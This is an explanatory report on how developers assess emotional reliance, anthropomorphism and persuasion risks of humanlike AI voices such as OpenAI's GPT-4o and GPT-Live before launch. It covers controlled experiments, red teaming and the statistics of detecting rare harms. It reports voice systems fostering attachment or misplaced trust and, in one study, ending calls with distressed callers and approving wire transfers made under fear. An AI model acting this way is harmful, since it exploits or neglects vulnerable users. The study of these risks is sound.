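# Assessing emotional reliance and persuasion risks of humanlike AI voices before launch

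## Humanlike AI voices and the risks at issue

A voice AI system lets a person talk with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and hear its answers in synthetic speech. The first systems took several seconds to reply and sounded stilted. Current ones answer about as fast as people answer each other, can laugh and vary their tone, and murmur "mhmm" while the user is still talking. Developers have therefore had to ask, before releasing a new voice, whether it will lead people to treat the system as a person, become attached to it, or change their opinions because of it. This is hard to test, largely because a test session lasts minutes and attachment may take weeks to show.

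OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a natural case to study. ChatGPT has had three voice system designs since 2023, and OpenAI published safety reports on the last two.

### Three designs of voice system

The oldest design is a chain of separate models. In ChatGPT's original Voice Mode of September 2023, one model transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. The average delay was 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 as the language model and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024). The language model received only a transcript, so it could not distinguish "I'm fine" said in a shaking voice from "I'm fine" said cheerfully. It also could not laugh, sing or express emotion aloud, because it produced only text for the third model to read.

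GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, replaced the chain with a speech-to-speech model, a single neural network that takes in and produces audio. ChatGPT users got it as Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), its report on the model's safety testing, gives a latency (the delay between the end of the user's speech and the start of the reply) of 232 milliseconds at best and 320 on average. A study reviewed in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* found that people answering yes-or-no questions in ten languages left a mean gap of 208 milliseconds, with averages ranging from 7 in Japanese to 469 in Danish. A newer study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found a mean of 59. GPT-4o's average response was therefore slower than the mean in either study, but faster than the Danish average.

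Advanced Voice Mode worked in strict turns. A small model, the turn detector, used silence to detect when the user had finished, and only then could the main model start. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) of OpenAI explain that a detector that triggers too early cuts the user off, while one that triggers too late makes the reply feel sluggish. A pause for thought or a passing lorry could set off a reply in the middle of the user's sentence.

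OpenAI removed the detector with GPT-Live in July 2026. The model is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), it decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It can say "mhmm" or "got it" while the user talks, or stay quiet while the user thinks. When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, GPT-Live passes it to a larger model and keeps the conversation going in the meantime.

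GPT-Live differs from Advanced Voice Mode more in conversational rhythm than in speed, so an assessor who compared the two on latency alone would miss most of the difference. Agora, a company that sells voice technology, timed all three designs and found that the old chain took about five seconds a turn, while GPT-Live was only 205 milliseconds faster than Advanced Voice Mode at the median. GPT-Live's delays varied about five times less. Agora also staged 60 false interruptions, of which Advanced Voice Mode mistook 22 for real ones and GPT-Live mistook one. However, GPT-Live was slower to stop talking when interrupted, and it introduced a new risk of joining conversations that were not addressed to it.

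### The concern as OpenAI stated it

OpenAI first demonstrated GPT-4o's voice publicly in a live event on May 13, 2024, where it spoke to employees in what Michigan Public (2024) called a "knowing, flirtatious tone." Many listeners thought the voice, Sky, sounded like the AI assistant Scarlett Johansson plays in the film *Her*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the word "her" after the event. Johansson, who had declined to lend ChatGPT her voice, brought in lawyers, and OpenAI paused Sky within the week but denied imitating her, according to Axios' *Scarlett Johansson says lawyers got OpenAI to shut down "Her" voice* (2024).

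Three months later, OpenAI described its own concerns in section 5.1 of the GPT-4o system card. It thought GPT-4o's audio might strengthen anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities such as feelings or intentions to a nonhuman system. It was also concerned about misplaced trust. Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently, and OpenAI warned that a realistic human voice could lead users to believe them more than they should. However, the company had picked its voices partly to inspire trust, which would extend to false statements as well as true ones. OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) lists "an approachable voice that inspires trust" among the casting criteria.

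OpenAI also worried that users who socialise with the model might need other people less. It granted that this could benefit lonely users, but said it could affect healthy relationships for others. It added in a footnote that people might turn to the model out of preference or because they have no alternative. This difference matters when judging harm, because someone who would otherwise have spent the evening in silence loses little by spending it with the assistant, while someone who would have phoned a friend loses more. Manners might also shift, since GPT-4o always let users interrupt and take over the conversation, which people do not tolerate from one another.

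According to OpenAI, the ability to remember details about users and complete tasks for them makes a system more compelling, but also makes users more likely to depend on it.

These risks were still conjecture in August 2024. OpenAI had noticed a few testers talking to the model as if they shared a bond with it, but it did not quantify the social risks and called for longer studies with more varied users. By the time it published the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), OpenAI was testing emotional reliance as a category before launch, alongside self-harm and sexual content. Its *Deployment safety* index now lists a card for an update, GPT-Live-1.1.

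Quartz (2026) reported that the company does not present the new voice mode as an AI companion, but people may still use it as one. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of these users had turned to general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and few to products sold as companions.

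### Anthropomorphism, reliance and persuasion can occur separately

Anthropomorphism concerns what a person takes the system to be, and it is often more a reflex than a considered belief. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) call it largely instinctive and unconscious in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*.

Emotional reliance means depending on an AI system for comfort or company in a way that may harm the user or displace other people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses a somewhat narrower working definition, based on signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. Enjoying the conversations is not enough to meet either definition.

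A persuasive effect is the change in people's opinions or behaviour that a message or conversation causes, compared with a control group.

Anthropomorphism, emotional reliance and persuasion can occur separately. Suppose a nurse, Ruth, has moved to a new city and talks to a voice assistant on the drive home from night shifts. She might call it "he" and apologise for interrupting it, but never think of it on her days off, which would be anthropomorphism without reliance. Or she might insist, correctly, that it is software, but be so unable to settle after a shift without it that she turns down breakfast with her colleagues. That would be reliance with hardly any anthropomorphism. Or she might ask it once about a pay offer that her union is voting on, and vote differently as a result. This kind of persuasion doesn't require attachment, since a leaflet could have the same effect. OpenAI's 2024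 ratings are consistent with this view, with GPT-4o's persuasion risk rated low for voice and medium for text, though the company tested the two by different methods.

Emotional reliance and persuasion can reinforce each other. Studies reviewed by Ibrahim and colleagues link humanlike behaviour in AI systems to higher perceived accuracy and to unrealistic emotional attachment. But a voice could do well on a test of one effect and badly on a test of the other, so assessors need to measure each separately.

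### What the model says, how the user perceives it, what happens to the user

For each effect, an assessor can collect evidence about the model's behaviour, the user's perception of it, or the outcome for the user over time. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes, for AI safety in general, between tests of a system's capabilities, tests of people interacting with it, and studies of its impact on society. The paper argues that capability tests can give early warning but cannot establish a risk of harm on their own, because harm depends on who uses the system, for what purpose and in what circumstances.

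Suppose Ruth's assistant greets her with "I missed you last night." That greeting is model behaviour. A grader can find it in a transcript, and a developer can run thousands of such checks before launch without recruiting any users. However, a transcript leaves out the delivery, which is a large part of a voice product's behaviour. Whether Ruth feels missed is a matter of perception, so the assessor has to ask her or study how she talks about the assistant. If she has stopped ringing her sister on Sundays two months later, that is an outcome. It takes two months to observe, and the assistant may not have caused it, since her sister may have started working weekends. To find out whether the voice makes such withdrawal more common, the assessor has to compare many users like Ruth with similar people who had a different voice or none.

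There is decent evidence that a chatbot's behaviour affects how humanlike people find it. Ibrahim and colleagues had a language model play the user in 960 five-turn text conversations with each of four chatbots, and graded the replies for 14 humanlike behaviours, such as claiming feelings or validating the user. For nine of the 14, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn, so a test of only the first reply would have missed them. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,101 people to one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, one prompted to show many of these behaviours and the other few. After 10 to 20 minutes of typed conversation, people rated the first version 4 out of 5 for humanlikeness and the second 3.25. The study covered wording but not voice cues, and its conversations were too short to show the effects of long-term use.

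How people perceive a model is a much less reliable guide to how it affects them. Kirk and colleagues ran a trial in which people talked to a text model every weekday for four weeks. Versions that sought a relationship with the user were more engaging at first but then lost most of that advantage. Over the same weeks, users' sadness at the end of conversations grew, and their psychosocial health showed no discernible benefit. First-session ratings would have suggested a better outcome. The same caution applies to OpenAI's launch comparison, in which people strongly preferred GPT-Live to Advanced Voice Mode, because that preference reflects perception after matched conversations of only 5 to 10 minutes.

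### Scale of use and the order of assessment

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation. Dictation only turns speech into text, so fewer people hold spoken conversations, and OpenAI has not published how many. In November, it said that voice use had nearly doubled since the GPT-Live launch and that virtually all voice users were now on the new system, but it again gave no totals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT's Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026). Advanced and Standard Voice leave ChatGPT's voice settings on December 11, 2026, although video and screen sharing will still depend on Advanced Voice Mode for some time.

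Even if just 50 million people used the voice each week, a harm to one in a thousand of them would affect 50,000 people. A trial with a thousand participants would include one such case on average, which is too few to draw a conclusion from.

No single method is therefore enough, and the order in which assessors use them matters. It makes sense to start by isolating the features that make a voice seem human, because the developer can still change them. Red teaming comes next, with people deliberately probing the whole system for harmful behaviour. Trials lasting several weeks then test for attachment that a single session cannot reveal. Scoring the model's replies checks its behaviour across far more conversations than any trial could include, and persuasion experiments test its effect on opinions. Monitoring after launch is for effects too rare or too slow to appear earlier. The release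 decision is made before that monitoring starts, but it comes last in the assessment because whoever makes it has to weigh the existing evidence and judge how much harm the monitoring would catch in time.

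## Testing which features of a voice make it seem human

A new voice usually differs from the old one in several ways. It may sound warmer, answer sooner, murmur while the user talks and choose friendlier words. If people then find it more human, the developer does not know which change to undo. A controlled experiment isolates the effect of one feature by changing only that feature and randomly assigning people to the versions.

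Wording is the hardest thing to keep the same when comparing voices, and in the Gemini experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, wording alone made the chatbot seem more human. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight versions of an AI adviser that varied in name, picture and writing style. Humanlike writing raised perceived anthropomorphism more than a human name or photo did, though differences between the eight versions explained less than 2 percent of the variation in ratings.

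Recordings make it easy to change only the tone of a voice. An actor or a speech synthesiser reads the same sentences in a flat and an expressive tone, and listeners rate the clips. However, the listeners never talk to the voice. To test a live conversation, the assessor can have a language model write the replies and a synthesiser read them in one of two tones, so that the tone cannot influence the words directly. What users say will still vary, so the assessor has to compare transcripts afterwards.

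Voice features are harder to test in a speech-to-speech model, because one network produces both the words and the tone. An instruction to sound warm may also make it say warmer things. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in their trial for MIT and OpenAI, where prompts set the neutral and engaging voices. Outside researchers can now attempt such experiments on OpenAI's newest voice, because developers have more control over how it speaks (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). They would have to check that changing how it speaks doesn't also change what it says.

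*Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* found that sticking closely to a script had no significant effect on how empathetic human interviewers seemed, but automating the interviewer reduced perceived empathy.

An assessor should choose what to tell participants about the speaker as carefully as the script. In *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, Fan and Liu played short voice messages to 53 people, telling about half of them that the speaker was human and the rest that it was an AI. Both groups heard a mixture of human and synthetic clips. People who believed the speaker was human rated it 1.16 points higher for trust on a seven-point scale, and were more willing to donate or follow advice. ChatGPT users know they are talking to software, so an assessor should tell every participant that the voice is an AI.

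### Questionnaires for humanness, social presence and trust

Researchers often measure perceived humanness with the Godspeed questionnaire, which Bartneck and colleagues developed for robots, or with a similar set of opposed adjectives. *Human-Delivered Conversation Versus AI Chatbot Conversation in Increasing Heart Attack Knowledge* uses five pairs: natural or fake, humanlike or machine-like, conscious or unconscious, lifelike or artificial, and adaptive or rigid. People rate the system on a seven-point scale between the two words in each pair, and the researchers average the five ratings. Looking at each pair separately is also useful, because someone can find a voice lifelike without thinking it conscious.

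There is some evidence that scores for perceived humanness track whether people believe an AI is a person. In *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human*, 31 of 92 people who had chatted by text with a health chatbot thought it was a person. Each extra point of perceived humanness was associated with 1.81 times the odds of that belief.

Social presence is the feeling of being with someone rather than operating a device. Trust questionnaires ask whether people would rely on the system or take its advice, and a behavioural measure, such as whether they actually take the advice, is a useful check on their answers. Presence and trust need their own questions because they cannot be inferred from humanness alone. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,000 conversations with language models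 and found that warmth predicted both trust and perceived anthropomorphism, while competence predicted only trust. A voice could therefore gain trust by sounding capable without scoring higher on a humanness scale.

### Speech instead of text

Research on "computers as social actors" has long held that people respond to machines with the habits they use with each other, and *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?* describes voice as crucial to this. Schroeder and Epley ran some of the clearest early experiments. In three of them, according to PsyPost, people were more inclined to think a message came from a human when they heard it than when they read it.

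Those participants were guessing who had produced the words. ChatGPT users don't have to guess and may treat the voice as a person anyway, so the experiments are only indirectly relevant here. Fang and colleagues compared text with speech in a more recent trial, but they designed it to measure effects on people's lives, such as loneliness, over four weeks.

### Expressive delivery

Emotional tone is easier to isolate, since a speaker can read the same sentence in several tones. In their first study, Fan and Liu used 20 neutral Mandarin sentences, such as a notice that a parcel would arrive that day. Trained speakers and a speech synthesiser produced happy, sad, angry, fearful and neutral versions of each sentence. The 38 listeners recognised the intended emotion in 80 percent of the human clips and 73 percent of the synthetic ones. They gave the human clips about 5.5 out of 7 for naturalness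 and the synthetic clips about 4, but found the emotion equally strong in both.

Across clips, naturalness correlated strongly with jitter (0.73) and shimmer (0.76), the tiny irregularities in pitch and loudness that a real voice has from one vibration to the next. These correlations don't show that the irregularities make a voice seem human. To test that, an experimenter would have to add them to the synthetic clips and change nothing else.

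Earlier comparisons of human and synthetic voices have produced conflicting results, possibly because the voices were poorly matched. Do and colleagues found a synthetic voice less trustworthy than a human one, but their two voices differed by 79 percent in pitch. *Voice and Choice* describes an experiment by Abdulrahman and colleagues in which the two voices were similarly expressive. They found no significant difference in trust, in the sense of being together, or in how well people felt they worked with the speaker. If this null result is right, how a voice delivers its lines matters more than whether a person recorded them.

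Extra expression may not make a voice more popular. *EmojiVoice* (2025) compared three voices for a robot, and people recognised the most expressive one as such but more often chose a merely pleasant voice as their favourite. A voice also doesn't have to be human to earn trust. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners rated generic AI voices slightly more trustworthy than human ones, at 57.9 against 53.8, and much more dominant. *Talking body* cites an older finding that a "smiling voice" sustained people's trust in an agent even when they had evidence against it, which is more worrying for a developer concerned about misplaced trust.

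None of these experiments used a speech-to-speech system. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine, including GPT-4o. People listened to recorded conversations of 20 to 60 seconds and decided whether one speaker was human or machine. Across 2,968 judgments, listeners took the systems for human 7 to 31 percent of the time, depending on the system. They recognised real people as human 87 percent of the time in English and 70 percent in Chinese. The systems came close to human level on logic and memory but fell short on rhythm, intonation, emotional expression and persona.

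This comparison suggests which features to test, but it doesn't isolate the effect of delivery, because the nine systems also chose their own words. The researchers also evened out the pauses and removed many of the human conversations with interruptions, so the results don't measure the effect of timing. They finished collecting judgments in September 2025, ten months before GPT-Live came out.

### Reply delay

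*Beyond Words* (2025) reviews experiments in which people found text chatbots more humanlike and more socially present when they paused before replying than when they replied almost instantly. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that answers from current language models seemed less thoughtful and less useful when they began after about two seconds than after a longer, moderate delay. People apparently took the wait as time spent thinking.

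People judge a voice system less favorably when it is slow to respond. The best experiment on this is *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025). In it, 54 people wore virtual reality headsets and talked freely with nine characters, such as a hotel receptionist and a museum volunteer. Each character answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. The researchers rotated the delays among the characters so that no character was always slow.

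Longer delays made the characters seem less engaging and less competent, worsened people's impression of them, and left people less willing to talk to them again. The effect on discomfort was small. Most of these effects came at the longest delay. When the characters waited in silence, increasing the delay from 1.5 to 4 seconds made them seem slower but did not significantly change any other rating. When asked for their favourite character, 31 of the 54 people picked one that had answered after 1.5 seconds, compared with the 18 expected by chance.

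Maslych and colleagues tested no delay shorter than 1.5 seconds, but GPT-4o already answered in about a third of a second on average. Their experiment therefore doesn't cover the delays typical of a current voice. They also didn't ask how human the characters seemed. Danish speakers average gaps of more than 400 milliseconds, so a long-standing claim cited in *Wait for It* (2026), that people hear any gap over 200 milliseconds as hesitation, confusion or withdrawal, can't hold everywhere. Published experiments haven't settled whether cutting a delay from 500 to 300 milliseconds makes an AI voice seem more human.

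### Listening signals

Backchannels are the short responses, such as "mhmm" and "oh no", that a listener makes without taking over the conversation. Tran, Cha and Jeong (2025), in *A Robot That Listens*, tested them with a robot that asked nine increasingly personal questions, from whether people would like to be famous to whose death in the family would disturb them most. The robot listened silently to 20 people. For another 20, it gave backchannels suited to the mood of the answer, with matching facial expressions and gestures. For the last 20, it did the same and then replied with an empathetic paraphrase written by GPT-4o.

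Backchannels alone barely changed people's opinion of the robot. The average rating for listening was 2.45 out of 4 for the silent robot and 2.6 with backchannels, a difference well within chance. It rose to 3.4 when the robot also paraphrased. Perceived empathy, closeness, trust and social presence did not differ significantly between any of the groups. One participant found the robot's comments during their answers awkward.

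Facial expressiveness did differ between the groups. Software that scores it from 0 to 100 gave a median of 17 for people talking to the silent robot and 44 for those who got backchannels. People may have been responding to the backchannels without rating the robot higher for them, or simply mirroring its expressions. With 20 people in each group, the null results can rule out only large effects. *Alexa as an Active Listener* (Tran et al., 2022), an older experiment with 40 people, reported that backchannels from a smart speaker, given at partly random moments, did increase perceived emotional support and self-disclosure.

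Research on full-duplex models has so far focused on whether their listening signals sound right. In *Constructing Dynamic Conversations with Neural Back-channel Generation and Voice-line Scheduling* (2026), 20 people compared pairs of recordings and preferred the new method's backchannels to those of PersonaPlex, an open full-duplex model, 67.5 percent of the time. In *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models* (2026), 12 annotators rated the placement of backchannels, while *DuplexAct* (2026) used automated judges. Apparently, no published experiment has had people talk to a full-duplex system with and without listening signals and then rate its humanness or their trust in it.

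OpenAI is well placed to run such a test. It could mute the short sounds GPT-Live makes while the user is talking and leave everything else unchanged. Uberti and Malkani describe software that already separates these sounds from substantive interjections for the on-screen transcript, but muting them would require making that distinction in real time.

The experiment matters because users may hear "mhmm" as a sign that someone is paying attention, when the system may not have processed much beyond their words. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four commercial voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The systems ended calls with crying callers who insisted that nothing was wrong, and approved wire transfers that callers had authorised in frightened voices. They did not test GPT-Live.

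### The voice's apparent gender

A male and a female voice also differ in pitch, accent, pace and warmth. An experiment with one of each compares only those two voices, so an assessor needs several of each gender. Comparing existing ChatGPT users would not isolate the effect of gender either, because they choose from nine voices, and people who pick a certain voice may differ from the rest.

*Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (Jain and Wang, 2026) avoided the second problem. Business students debated strategy questions, such as what Netflix should spend its money on, with an AI that always took the other side. Students chose whether to type or talk, but the spoken debates were randomly assigned a male voice (218 conversations) or a female one (240). The voice's gender affected none of the outcomes, but these were features of the students'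 own arguments, such as length, repetition and range of ideas. The researchers did not measure how human the voice seemed or how far students trusted it, so the null result is not evidence that a voice's gender has no effect on either.

### Crossing two features

Testing features one at a time can mislead if they strengthen each other's effects. A two-by-two experiment avoids this by testing every combination of two versions of two features. Suppose a developer recruits 400 people to ask an AI assistant the same questions about a cancelled train, and the assistant answers from a fixed script. Each combination of flat or expressive delivery and a 1.5 or 0.3 second delay is given to 100 people. Everyone then rates how human the assistant seems on a scale from 1 to 7, with 7 the most human. The average ratings below are invented for this example.

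| | 1.5-second delay | 0.3-second delay | Gain from shorter delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat delivery | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Expressive delivery | 3.8 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Gain from expression | 0.8 | 1.6 | |

A feature's main effect is the gain it produces, averaged over both versions of the other feature. For expressive delivery, that is the average of 0.8 and 1.6, or 1.2 points. For the shorter delay, it is the average of 0.4 and 1.2, or 0.8 points.

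The interaction is the difference between the two gains (1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 points). If the effects of the two features added up, the fast, expressive voice would score 4.2 (the starting 3.0, plus 0.8 for expression and 0.4 for speed). It scores 5.0, so speed raises the score more for an expressive voice than for a flat one. The main effect of delay, which averages the two gains, therefore describes neither voice well. A developer who tested delay only on the flat voice would see a gain of 0.4 and might decide that speed hardly matters.

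Measuring an interaction as precisely as a main effect takes many more people. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.3 points for each main effect and 0.6 for the interaction, so the interaction could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.4. Reducing the interaction's margin to 0.3 would take about 1,600 people. When a small experiment finds no interaction, there is often one it failed to detect.

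In Maslych and colleagues' delay experiment, some characters filled the wait with a thinking gesture and a phrase like "Hmm, let's see..." This made replies seem significantly quicker at delays of 4 and 6.5 seconds but not at 1.5 seconds, when there was little silence to fill. Of the six ratings, only perceived speed showed a significant interaction between filler and delay length.

In the invented example, the developer could lower the humanness rating from 5.0 to 3.8 by restoring the longer delay, or to 3.4 by flattening the delivery. Either change would probably make the product less pleasant to use, and the experiment can't show whether users would rely on it less.

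### OpenAI's preference tests for GPT-Live

OpenAI's published comparison of GPT-Live with Advanced Voice Mode was not an experiment of this kind. Testers held matched conversations of 5 to 10 minutes with the two systems and compared them on turn-taking, interruptions, flow, naturalness and overall preference. According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, they preferred GPT-Live-1, the version for paying users, to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7 percent of the time, and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini 69.2 percent of the time.

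These are clear wins, but they don't show which feature caused them, because GPT-Live introduced a new way of handling turns, remastered voices and a stronger model all at once. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-Live-1 at its highest reasoning setting scored 84.2 percent and Advanced Voice Mode scored 45.3 percent. Some testers may have preferred GPT-Live because it gave better answers.

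OpenAI says it built the tests to measure "pleasantness and the flow of conversation", which fairly describes what they can show. Ruth, the nurse who talks to her assistant on the drive home, would probably vote for the voice that lets her finish her sentences. She would vote the same way whether that voice turned out to be a harmless convenience or led her to stop having breakfast with her colleagues. Adding a humanness scale and a few trust questions to the same sessions would have taken each tester a couple of minutes.

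OpenAI tested safety separately. On difficult prompts about emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 scored slightly worse than the voice that testers had liked less, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

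## Red-teaming sessions and what they can detect

Red teamers probe the whole system, so they can find problems that nobody predicted, while a controlled experiment can only test the features that someone thought to vary. OpenAI's first published hint that people might bond with GPT-4o's voice came from pre-launch testing, which included red teaming.

### GPT-4o's testers in 2024

Between early March and late June 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 people outside the company access to GPT-4o. They came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages between them and had backgrounds in fields such as psychology, persuasion, anthropology and child safety.

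The red-teaming had four phases. In the first, 10 people tested an unfinished version on an internal tool, where each conversation was one prompt and one reply. In the second, 30 people tested a version with early safeguards and could hold longer conversations. In the third, 65 people tested improved safeguards, still on the internal tool. Testers did not use Advanced Voice Mode in the iPhone app until the fourth phase, when 65 people talked to it in real time, as a customer would.

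OpenAI published only one of the remarks that suggested a bond between early testers and the model: "This is our last day together." It did not say whether the speaker was a red teamer or an internal user, how many people made similar remarks, or what the model answered. OpenAI thought the remarks looked benign but called for longer studies, both its own and independent academic ones. It also planned to examine how combining voice with other features might affect people's behaviour.

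A tester whose access was about to end could have meant the sentence as a plain fact, a joke, or a way to see how the model handled a goodbye. But it suggests that the speaker had used the model on more than one day. If so, the only example OpenAI published did not come from a single short session.

OpenAI had little to compare its red-teaming findings with. According to The New York Times, the company had never studied its users' emotional attachment until its safety researchers later teamed up with MIT to do so. One of the researchers described the work as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find."

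### GPT-Live's testers in 2026

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its new models. GPT-Live's red teaming also covered emotional reliance, along with self-harm, scams and manipulation, impersonation, and voices that sound like a child's. The closest subject on the earlier list for GPT-4o's testers was anthropomorphism.

OpenAI first red-teamed a version of GPT-Live that had no safety training, to learn how it behaved by default, and ran two more rounds as it improved the safeguards. The early findings helped OpenAI decide to prioritize mitigations for emotional reliance, sexual content and self-harm. The model already complied with OpenAI's policies on voice cloning and impersonation. OpenAI reports that the later rounds confirmed its mitigations were robust.

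Testers worked with the model without the safeguards that can steer or end a conversation in the finished product. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses in the training that a filter might hide. However, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) of OpenAI point out in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that a model without its full safeguards does not represent the safety of the product people will use.

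OpenAI published much less about this exercise than about the one for GPT-4o. It didn't disclose the number of testers or the length of their sessions, and it released no transcripts. The system card credits internal and external testers, but OpenAI's launch announcement mentions only internal experts. The company also didn't describe what made emotional reliance a priority. Testers may have heard the model claim to need them, or they may have felt drawn in by a voice that said nothing wrong, and these two problems would need different remedies.

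Without those details, "robust" probably means that testers could no longer get the model to give bad replies. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether users will grow attached to a model whose replies are fine.

### What short sessions miss

The most serious reported cases involved long-term chatbot use. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) cites two suicides that followed weeks or months of intensive use of companion chatbots, though the reports do not establish that the chatbots caused them. Red teaming is usually briefer. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Of the nine human exercises they sorted by duration, two took less than an hour, four took hours or days, and three took weeks. Ahmad and colleagues do not include brief exposure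 among their six limitations of red teaming, which include its cost and the harm it can do to testers.

A short session may also miss weaknesses in the safeguards that appear only over time. OpenAI has said its safeguards need strengthening in long conversations.

Novelty can make people respond more or less strongly to a voice at first than they will later. Someone new to an expressive voice may be charmed by a laugh that would grate by the second week. Someone else may feel so silly talking to a phone that they reveal nothing personal until the tenth conversation. Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial showed that later reactions can differ from early ones.

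A red-teaming transcript may also be role-play from start to finish, so it may not show what the tester feels. A tester who says "I love you" to see how the voice responds leaves the same transcript as a user who means it. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, faced a similar problem with chats donated by users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. They discarded 41 of the 155 transcripts because these were entirely role-play, and a line spoken in character need not reflect what the user feels.

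The people most likely to become dependent are also unlikely to be on the red team. Developers recruit testers for their expertise. Ahmad and colleagues suggest varying testers' profession, education, age, gender, location and language, but don't mention loneliness or mental health. Recruiting very lonely people would give a better test, but it would expose them to the suspected harm and then they would lose access to the voice. As a compromise, some researchers have psychologists play vulnerable users. The psychologists can judge whether the replies are safe for such a person, but not how it would feel to depend on them.

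A new account also has no history, whereas ChatGPT's voice can draw on memories from earlier conversations. After two months, Ruth's assistant might have stored that her sister is called Anne, that she dreads the February rota and that she was upset on Tuesday. If it asks about Tuesday, that may affect her more than a warm tone would. A tester could type in an invented history beforehand, but the assistant would then mention events that never happened to the tester.

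Even a convincing sign of attachment does not show that the voice caused it, since some people get attached to things that cannot talk, such as their cars. Red teaming has no comparison group to test this. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar criticism of red teaming for dangerous capabilities, where reports rarely compare what people achieve with a model to what they could achieve with a web search. OpenAI did have an untrained baseline for GPT-Live, but it allowed a comparison between versions of the model rather than between groups of people.

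Finally, a session reveals little about the rest of a tester's life, where emotional reliance would do harm. Of the 114 transcripts that Nguyen and colleagues kept, 63.2 percent contained at least one behaviour linked to overreliance, but only 10.5 percent contained observable evidence of harm. Some harm may never have come up in the conversations. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) took a more direct approach that red-teaming sessions do not include, surveying 439 chatbot users a second time and relating their use to their well-being and contact with other people.

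### The chance of seeing a rare sign

If 1 user in 1,000 would show some sign of attachment during a first session, such as telling the voice they will miss it, there is only about a 9.5 percent chance that any of 100 testers would show it. Each tester has a 99.9 percent chance of not showing it, so the chance that none of them does is 0.999^100, or about 90.5 percent.

If a proportion *p* of users would show the sign in one session and *n* people each have one session, the chance that at least one of them shows it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for three team sizes.

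| Users who would show the sign in a first session | 100 testers | 1,000 testers | 3,000 testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% | 95.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 25.9% |
| None, because the sign takes weeks to develop | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. A random sample of 100 weekly users would have about a 14 percent chance of including at least one such person. The estimate covers all use of ChatGPT, not just voice. It also covers a week of ordinary use by people who may have had the product for years, so the rate among new testers in their first ten minutes is probably lower.

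Finding no warning signs is therefore weak evidence of safety. If none of 100 testers shows a given sign, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, because a team of 100 would miss a sign that common roughly one time in 20. Dividing three by the number of testers is the usual shortcut for estimating this upper limit. Among 50 million weekly users, 3 percent would be 1.5 million people.

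Seeing a sign once in testing gives little information about how common it is. If exactly one tester in 100 shows it, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate among users runs from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 18. A remark like "This is our last day together" can prompt a study, but it isn't enough to estimate a rate.

The bottom row of the table is the most important for a voice people may use every day. Suppose 1 user in 100 becomes distressed at losing the voice, but only after three weeks of daily conversations. Testing 10,000 people for one session each would never reveal this. If 100 testers talk to the voice once a day for four weeks, the chance of seeing at least one case is 63 percent. With 300 testers, the chance rises to 95 percent, and the total is 8,400 conversations, fewer than the 10,000 single sessions.

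These figures overstate what red teaming can detect, because they assume that testers resemble users. Suppose that only very lonely people show the sign, that they make up 1 in 50 users, and that 1 in 20 of them shows it in a first session. The overall rate is still 1 in 1,000. A team of any size with no very lonely members would never see the sign, while a team of 100 very lonely testers would have a 99.4 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

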